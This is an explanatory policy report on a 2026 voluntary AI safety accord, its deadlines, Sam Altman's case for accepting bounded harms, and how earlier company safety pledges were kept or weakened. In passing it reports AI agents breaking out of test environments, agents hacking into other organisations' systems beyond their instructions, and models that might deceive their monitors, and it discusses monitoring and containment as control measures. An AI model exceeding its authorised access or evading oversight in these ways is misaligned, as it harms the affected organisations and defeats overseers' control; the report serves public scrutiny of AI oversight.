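On 3 December, Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates for the accord's four pledges. Semafor first reported the dates, and the White House published the commitments that evening on Rapid Response 47, one of its X accounts. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the dates as "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding" accord. Six executives signed the accord, but the December statement is the White House's account of what their companies agreed to, so a company could more easily dispute its wording.

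The first two columns of the table follow the list that Stan drew from the statement. The other columns list what evidence would show that a company had kept each commitment, who could check it, and what would probably happen if the company missed the deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Convincing proof | Who could check | If a company misses the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A document giving the team's leader, its powers and the systems it covers | The auditor and the board committee | Outsiders might never know |
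| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | An agreement that the auditor confirms, with its scope and start date | Anyone, if both sides announce it | Reporters would ask why the company had named nobody |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap | Anyone | The failure would be public the next day |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The written standards, and records showing that staff apply them | The auditor and the board committee | Outsiders might learn of it only from a leak |
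| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Minutes of the meeting and the papers the directors received | The directors, and sometimes shareholders | The company could say that it had tried |

No company faces a formal penalty for missing any of these dates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The task force can summon the company to another meeting or criticise it in public. It could also list the companies that missed deadlines in its report, which is due 12 days after the January deadline. This would require no extra resources and would probably be its most effective tool, but it would mean telling the president that his accord was not working.

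The internal team is the easiest commitment for a company to claim it has met. All six companies already have staff who test models, so a company could rename an existing group on 30 December. To convince a sceptic, it would have to show that the team can do something new, such as pausing a test without permission from the executive who wants the results.

The commitment on auditors sets a date for hiring one but not for starting or finishing the work. A company could sign an agreement on 31 December for an assessment that begins in the summer. The wording is otherwise a little more demanding than the accord's. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives the full phrase as "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the last four words apply to the auditor as well as the team, the auditor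 must assess whether the models are safe, whereas the accord only requires a check that the company's controls work as the company intended. But the phrase may only be a loose summary of the accord, and a company that preferred the easier task could read it that way.

The roadmap is the only commitment that requires a company to announce anything, which makes it the most useful to outsiders. It should describe how the company will introduce controls that monitor alignment and stop models from getting into other systems. A company could meet the deadline with a vague promise of "continued investment in monitoring" through 2027, but a good roadmap would list each control, say where it will operate and give a date for introducing it. Readers could then check in June, for example, whether the company had connected its monitoring to its research runs by May, as promised.

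The White House statement words one of the accord's promises differently, which could cause trouble. The accord promises controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", while the statement says models are not to access systems "in unexpected ways". If a developer knows that its agents tend to break out of test environments, another breakout is still unintended but hardly unexpected. The White House probably did not mean to weaken the promise, and the signed text should count for more.

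The phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves a similar gap, because each of the six companies is to set its own minimum. One might require a person to respond to every serious alert within 30 minutes, and another within two working days. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they would do well to set a shared minimum at the first meeting.

The board meeting has the weakest wording of the five. The companies "committed" to having standards in place but only "will aim to" have the committee meet. But the committee is to review the company's compliance with the accord, which the accord did not clearly assign to anyone. Directors who conclude that the company has broken a pledge would have to record that in the minutes or knowingly leave it out. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand to see minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating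 suspected wrongdoing, though they may have to go to court to get them.

The timing undermines this review. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day has 31 days before the committee is due to meet. METR needed eleven weeks to answer a single question at Anthropic. Most committees would therefore judge compliance from what the company's own managers told them, using standards that might be only days old. A second meeting in the summer, once the committees had an auditor's report, would be much more useful, but the companies have not agreed to a date for one.

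Stan's report of 6 December 2026 is the most recent news of the deadlines. The first deadline was then 25 days away, so no company could have missed one yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had a head start because they had already named outside evaluators.

The meeting on 3 December also dealt with encryption. The Jerusalem Post reports that officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The reassurance may well be correct, but it came jointly from the companies that made the discoveries and the officials who are supposed to oversee them. An independent overseer would have made its statement separately from the companies.

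### The president's statements

The task force answers to Trump, who decides how much weight to give its warnings. In the spring, his position was mostly about China. In May, he rejected an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order proposed a voluntary 90-day preview, in which developers would let others examine a new model before its release. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Anthropic had already voluntarily delayed Mythos and shared a preview with 150 important organisations and people in cyber defence.

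His statements in the autumn moved back and forth:

- On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 29 September, he rejected calls for "guardrails" in the morning and released the accord late that evening. He also described the contest with China as a race with no "second place".
- On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force.
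- In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump at least partly changed his mind in these two months. He would have had no reason to set up a task force on the danger if he still considered it a hoax, and by November he was talking about managing risks. The summer's hacking incidents, the polls and the approaching midterm elections are all plausible causes, but his statements do not show which mattered most.

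Trump's position on law changed much less. His seemingly contradictory remarks of early November and 19 November are consistent if "guardrails" means measures that companies adopt themselves and "regulation" means rules that the government enforces. The accord consists of guardrails in this sense, since each company designs its own "robust" controls. On that reading, the task force has the president's support when it asks for dates, reports and meetings, but would probably lose that support if it asked for the power to punish a company that ignored its requests.

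## Sam Altman's case for accepting some harms

Even good controls will not prevent every harm. In an interview Politico published on 4 October 2026, five days after the signing, Sam Altman argued that the world should accept some harms because preventing them all would mean giving up too much.

Politico interviewed Altman for the first edition of *Decoded*, its daily technology newsletter and podcast, and asked how he and OpenAI differed from Anthropic and Dario Amodei on new rules for AI. Altman replied that there was "a lot of daylight" between them, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026). He said that OpenAI, unlike "some of the stricter AI safety people", believed the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. He added that a "lighter touch regulatory stance"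 meant accepting some harm while society worked out how to become resilient.

Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned both this remark and the accord in a headline the next day. The article discussed Altman's position alongside Greg Brockman's signature and noted that the accord's voluntary standards fell short of what Amodei wanted. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, the interview also covered the accord, but Altman was answering a question about Anthropic when he spoke of bad things. It was still reasonable to connect the remark to the accord, because the accord is about as light as regulation can get, and an argument for tolerating some harm also supports something like it.

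### What he accepted and what he rejected

Several headlines gave the impression that Altman would accept almost anything. One was Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (2026), which accuses him of wanting to give the industry a pass while its models break into government systems. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reported critics' horror at his remark.

Altman wanted the world to "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand" in exchange for benefits and liberty, but not to accept "the really catastrophic risk". A bounded risk, in this sense, can do only a limited amount of damage. He listed major hacks, scams and other misuse as acceptable, and gave a serious loss of control to AI as his example of an unacceptable risk.

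*OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) wrongly presents Altman's remarks as a rejection of Anthropic's call for slower development. Altman had backed that call three weeks earlier, on the day Amodei made it. In October the two men disagreed about how strict the rules should be, which is a separate question from how fast to build new models.

In a podcast interview that TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* (2026) covered on 5 November, Altman described two ways that AI could go badly wrong. People could intentionally or accidentally hand control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to take it back, or one person, company or country could become much too powerful. The second danger helps explain his position in October, because he thinks tight restrictions on AI could themselves lead to disaster.

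### The argument in steps

Altman made his case in conversation, and it is easier to assess as four claims.

1. Preventing all misuse of AI would require severe limits on who can use it.
2. Those limits would deprive people of AI's benefits and of a say in the future.
3. People will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.
4. The world should therefore accept harms that are limited and understood, though not catastrophic ones.

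People already reason this way about other technologies. Criminals use email for fraud, and a government could stop nearly all of it by licensing only a few thousand trustworthy people to send messages. Hardly anyone would want that, because everyone else would lose far more than fraud takes from them now. Altman is right if restricting AI would likewise do much more harm than it prevented.

### Limits on access

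The first claim is true, but it only rules out an extreme policy. A company can make misuse rarer without making it impossible, and OpenAI does. When it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the rest of the model to selected organisations first and then to paying customers.

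OpenAI also described several layers of protection against cyber abuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses other software to detect the ones that get through, and looks for abusers afterwards to disrupt their work. Each layer lets some misuse through and inconveniences some honest users. Altman's argument leaves open the practical question of how strict each layer should be.

Altman also criticised people who think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. He said he understood this view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. Altman's objection to a monopoly does not count against the regulator that Amodei proposed, because it would leave several companies free to sell the models that passed its tests.

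The argument also doesn't cover the most serious incidents of 2026. Altman was talking about what people do with AI, but nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could have monitored its own tests properly without taking anything away from its customers.

### Who benefits and who agrees

Altman has worried for some time about people losing their say. In August, he told the podcaster David Senra that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. According to TechRadar, he also thought some people were so nervous about the size of the risks that they felt they needed to protect the world.

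Wide access gives people useful tools, and some people will use them to start businesses or learn skills that they could not have afforded otherwise. But it gives them little control over the technology. A ChatGPT subscriber has no vote on what OpenAI trains next, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model at any time. People have more control over a model that they can download and run themselves, though its developer can't change or withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

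The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam did not agree to that loss in exchange for a better chatbot. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". The paraphrase is unfair because Altman also counts the benefits to ordinary users, but Marcus is right that Altman's company profits from the trade-off he recommends.

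One answer is to compensate the people who are harmed. The United States has done this for rare injuries from childhood vaccines since the late 1980s. A tax on each dose pays for a fund, and injured people can claim from it without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The accord creates no such fund, so victims of an AI system have to sue and prove their case. A fund would be harder to run for AI because it is often difficult to show that a scammer used a particular company's model.

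People cannot each consent to a technology that affects everyone, but they can elect a legislature to decide for them. Congress has not passed a law setting how much harm from frontier models is acceptable. Axios (2026) reported in September that polls showed most Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Polls are a poor way to set safety standards, but Altman's argument relies on people having a say in the future, and that should include a say in how much risk AI companies may take.

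### Counting good and bad uses

The claim about orders of magnitude is plausible if it refers to the number of uses. Most people use chatbots for help with an email, some code or a question about their health, and there may well be thousands of them for every person planning a fraud.

But counting uses is the wrong approach when some do vastly more damage than others. If a model helps a billion people with their homework and one person with a pathogen that starts a pandemic, the overall result is terrible even though almost all the uses were good.

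TechSpot disputed the claim, arguing that the concrete benefits were hard to list, mostly scientific and often small, while the harms included job losses, pollution and noise from data centres, and copyright infringement. This understates the benefits. By September, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the time that many users save on everyday tasks adds up even though it isn't newsworthy. The criticism is fairer as a complaint about evidence, since Altman's reported remarks contain no estimate of the benefits or the harms.

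### Whether a risk is bounded

Altman's conclusion applies only to risks that are limited and understood, so someone has to identify them before the harm happens. For many kinds of misuse this is fairly easy. A single scam has a limited number of victims, and banks and police can learn from early cases. A company can release a model gradually, watch what goes wrong and tighten its safeguards.

Hacking is harder to classify. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya to damage computers in Ukraine. It spread around the world, shut down ports and factories, and caused roughly $10 billion of damage. Altman listed major hacks among the bad things he would accept, but a hack that damaging could count as catastrophic under the AI law in California, where his company is based. The law's threshold is more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

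OpenAI's statements also suggest that it often does not know a model's limits in advance. While testing Astra in August, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, it had concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level and could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

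OpenAI deserves credit for being cautious before it was certain, but "cannot rule out" describes a risk the company did not yet understand. Altman had not expected an AI system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem so soon, and he told Axios (2026) in September that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". It is difficult to set a reliable limit on the damage a model could do if its abilities surprise the people who built it.

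### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that wide access to AI produces 1,000 units of benefit a year and 10 units of ordinary harm, such as scams and small hacks. The benefits would be a hundred times larger than the harms, so Altman's claim about orders of magnitude would hold, and the net gain would be 990 units a year.

In the same example, a catastrophe that did 1,000,000 units of harm would cancel out a thousand years of benefits. Its average yearly harm is 1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that it happens in a given year. If that chance is 0.099%, or about once in a thousand years, the average harm is 990 units and the net gain disappears.

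| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Average yearly cost of catastrophe | Benefits minus all harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 980 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 890 |
| 0.099% | 990 | 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | −9,010 |

With these figures, ordinary harms such as scams barely affect the result. If they were ten times larger, the break-even chance would only fall from 0.099% to 0.09%.

So far, the example compares wide access with no AI at all, which is not the choice that governments face. Suppose that moderate limits, such as identity checks for the most dangerous abilities, would reduce the benefits to 900 units and the ordinary harms to 2. The net gain would be 898 units, 92 fewer than with wide access. Wide access loses that advantage if it adds just 0.0092 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe.

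Altman could reply that limits also carry a risk of catastrophe, because they might help one company or country become too powerful. If that risk were greater than the risk from wide access, the same arithmetic would favour wide access. Moderate limits on a few abilities seem unlikely to create so large a risk, but giving one laboratory sole control of AI might.

Altman believes that building frontier models can be justified, so he must think some chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction is low enough to accept. In his reported remarks, he does not say how low. Someone who considers such a catastrophe too bad to put a number on could not justify building these models, because any chance of it would outweigh all the benefits.

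### Measuring the rare case

Nobody can find out whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above or below 0.099% by waiting to see if one happens. It would take about 3,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.099%, and the models change every few months.

Engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents by breaking them into steps. A nuclear accident may require a pipe to burst and both a pump and its backup to fail, and engineers have records of how often each happens. A similar method may work for AI, and the accord's controls could supply some of the numbers.

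Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model attempts something catastrophic in one year out of ten. Monitoring misses one attempt in ten, and barriers fail to contain one in ten of those it misses. Multiplying the three figures gives a yearly chance of catastrophe of 0.1%, just above the break-even point. If the company forgets to connect the monitoring, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity tests, the chance rises to 1% and the average loss from catastrophe becomes ten times the benefits.

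An auditor could measure the second and third figures with staged attempts like those in the Larkspur example. The first figure is the weakest, because nobody has good data on how often a future model will attempt something catastrophic. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but a model that can deceive its monitor may also be unusually good at getting past the barriers.

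Altman's argument therefore depends on controls like the accord's, but better than the accord requires. An assessment of whether monitoring works "as intended" would produce these numbers only if the company intended its monitoring to catch a stated share of attempts wherever the model runs.

### What OpenAI did about pace

OpenAI acted more cautiously in the weeks before the interview than the headlines about the interview suggest. The company paused some training in August after the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller runs on hold.

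In mid-September, Altman said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it was aligned with their intentions. "We will not put the world in harm's way", he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Taken literally, this contradicts what he told Politico three weeks later. He probably meant large-scale harm in September and smaller harms in October, but he used broad language both times.

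A week before the accord, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called this a delay, while dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company had cancelled the release.

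Either way, OpenAI gave up a product launch just before its developer conference because of a risk it did not think it could control. That is good evidence that Altman's exception for catastrophic risk has some effect on what the company does. It is weaker evidence that the company can recognise such risks in time, since its agents had already spent months getting into other organisations' systems.

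### What OpenAI wants from the law

Altman's "lighter touch" is also compatible with some binding rules. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few laboratories building the most capable systems. These would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and international standards compatible with them.

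Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Brockman signed a set of voluntary commitments 20 days later. This was consistent with Lehane's position, because he had also promised to build voluntary standards with other companies as an immediate step, to complement the law, not replace it. Given what OpenAI had just published, its signature is not proof that the industry considers the accord sufficient.

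OpenAI has changed its position on state laws considerably. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it argued that a developer should be able to satisfy state rules by joining a comparable federal or international scheme. The company also lobbied against the bill that became California's frontier AI law. By July 2026, it was praising such laws as steps towards a national standard, an approach Lehane (2026) called "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

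In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring meant to catch conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on the independence and transparency of AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider.

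OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change its mind. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, said that stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He thought the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI itself made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned that start-ups often could not absorb the costs of compliance. The moat is less of a concern if the rules apply only to the largest developers, as OpenAI proposes.

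In his September statement, Lehane also called for a duty that the accord lacks. He wrote that when a model breaks through another organisation's security and accesses protected systems or confidential information, its developer should have to give the victim prompt written notice. OpenAI sent the Australian government its belated notice of the Medicare breach the day after Lehane's statement.

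## How earlier voluntary AI pledges were kept

The accord is at least the third set of safety promises that most of its signatories have made to a government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. Those five and SpaceX's xAI also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have since checked what the companies did to meet both sets of commitments.

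### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous faults, which is known as red-teaming.
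2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
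7. Study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and empower the teams that work on them.
8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments applied only to new models above a certain level of power, which the two versions defined differently. The July version covered models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without being bound. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

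The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance in the meantime, and only the commitment on public reports required a company to publish evidence.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Many disagreements came from the commitments' vague wording.

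The companies averaged 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Poor security would be worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have excellent security and not describe it, since the details would help an intruder. Still, five companies did score points, so some disclosure is possible.

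Other scores were probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related methods, partly because those that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

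Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify the team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI did not earn it, despite its high overall score. Like the earlier pledge, the accord uses the verb "empower" for its internal teams without defining it.

The study does not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but any company selling a product would do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, scored 74% on average, and the other ten scored 41%. The forum may have helped its members comply, but it is at least as likely that the commitments described what those six were already doing, since the White House had negotiated with most of them first.

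A promise made at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was easier to check. Four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given it that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute knew whether it had received a model, so the public learned of the problem within six months.

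### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies from several continents signed at Seoul, and four more joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the large American developers alongside G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu in Asia.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, which is a stronger commitment than any in the accord.

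Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. No outside body had the job of judging whether a framework was good enough or whether a company had followed it.

Twelve of the 20 companies, including all six signatories of the accord, have published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

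The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to produce frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). But at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It said it would finish the framework within three months but took six.

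The published frameworks scored low when assessed for quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%.

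No company at Seoul had promised to match the nuclear industry, which has had decades to develop its methods, so these scores do not mean that the companies kept only a fifth of their promises. But they had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and every one of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable limits, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

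### How the frameworks changed

Companies wrote their own Seoul frameworks and can revise them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent assessment of these frameworks, compared successive versions across twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers this share to a little under half.

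Some of the changes affected important safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had set one threshold for automated AI research at an acceleration of progress to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version referred only to "historical rates", although the company described the capability levels as sharper when it announced the update. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version of its framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

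Companies published some explanation for eight of the revisions, but did not properly identify 64% of the changes in them. For about half of these unidentified changes, the explanation mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and for the rest it did not mention the change in any way. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakening changes, compared with 52% of strengthening ones. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

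The finding that most changes weakened commitments is more reliable than the finding about unannounced changes. Zhu used versions of Claude to do much of the classification and to check the results, and no other person classified the changes independently. The models' classifications usually matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less often on whether the company had announced the change. Anyone can still check the individual examples against the published texts.

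Anthropic has the best record of explaining its changes, but it also made one of the most significant retreats. It usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit to its framework, but it did not do so for its largest revision, version 3.0, in early 2026. That version loosened Anthropic's commitments to act even if other companies did not, including its promise to pause. Anthropic explained its reasons at length but did not list every commitment it had changed.

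The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest broad comparison of company safety practices. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Nvidia was not graded.

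The institute campaigns for binding rules, and its grades depend on the experts' judgement. The experts could use only evidence from before 3 June, which excludes the summer's disclosures about hacking. Readers can confirm the retreat from pausing in the frameworks themselves, without relying on the grades.

A weaker promise does not always lead to worse conduct. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after loosening its pledge. But the company decided this at the time, and its written commitment gave outsiders little reason to expect it.

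### Why companies kept some promises and not others

Whether companies kept a pledge depended a good deal on its cost. They readily published their models' capabilities, which helps sales, and many adopted an existing industry standard for labelling AI images. Keeping a promise to stop developing a model can cost billions of dollars. Such promises cost nothing in 2024, when no model was close to the thresholds, and companies began to weaken them as their models improved. Outsiders can therefore judge little from a conditional promise until the condition is nearly met.

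Competition makes such a promise even harder to keep, because a pause by one company may not make the world safer. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against what their competitors were doing. If each company may go as far as the least careful one, a single company can lower the standard for all of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same argument about voluntary commitments in general.

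Investors add to the pressure. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded on concern for safety must act like a profit-maximising one to keep raising the money it needs. This may be too pessimistic about investors, who also lose money if a company causes a disaster, but it fairly describes the pressure in an ordinary year.

Precise wording makes a pledge easier to check when outsiders can see the result. The pledge to publish a framework by the Paris summit gave journalists a date and a document to look for. The 2023 commitment to publish reports on significant new public releases was less clear. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google had called the early version experimental, so it could argue that the real release had not happened yet.

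A precise promise is not much use if only the company can check whether it was kept. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI smarter than humans. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team. Outsiders could not have discovered the shortfall without a leak.

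These explanations overlap, because promises that are easy to keep are often also the ones companies are happy to prove they kept. Twenty-odd companies and three or four sets of promises are too few to separate the causes properly. Still, several companies that had no framework before Seoul produced one by the Paris deadline, even though they faced no penalty for refusing.

### The three sets of pledges compared

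| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats; loss of control; bias, privacy and other social harms | Severe risks, which each company defines | Biological, chemical and cyber threats; misaligned models; unintended access to computer systems |
| Outside checks | Outside red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
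| Publication | Reports on significant new models | A safety framework and information on how the company applies it | None in the text; a public roadmap agreed later |
| Dates | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None in the text; deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 agreed later |
| Enforcement | None | None | None |

The accord calls for an outsider to assess each company's controls as a whole and for directors to read the results, neither of which the earlier sets of pledges required. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a weakness these measures could address if the companies carry them out well.

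The accord requires companies to do less in public than the earlier pledges did. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report from each company six months after signing, which for the accord would be at the end of March 2027. Without such reports, a company could keep all four pledges and still score close to zero in a study like theirs. They also recommended tailoring commitments to each company's business, but the accord's text is the same for a chip maker as for a developer.

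The accord's four pledges also leave out the security of model weights, the area with the lowest score in 2023. An auditor could still examine it, because monitoring a model adds little safety once someone has stolen it.

### From pledge to law

A defender of the accord could accept all this and still argue that voluntary pledges are worth making because they create norms that the law later adopts. For example, Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, California's governor signed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

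The European Union took a similar approach. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. Signatories must review the framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Meta, whose chief executive later drafted the accord, refused to sign the code in 2025.

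These laws were easier to write because legislators could point to documents that companies had already published voluntarily. That made it hard for a developer to claim that producing them was impossible. The laws seem to have influenced the documents in turn. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although these often still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

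But the law also adopted some of the weaknesses. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but the developer still writes most of that framework. Vague frameworks are harder to violate, so the penalty gives cautious developers a reason to remove numbers and firm promises. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

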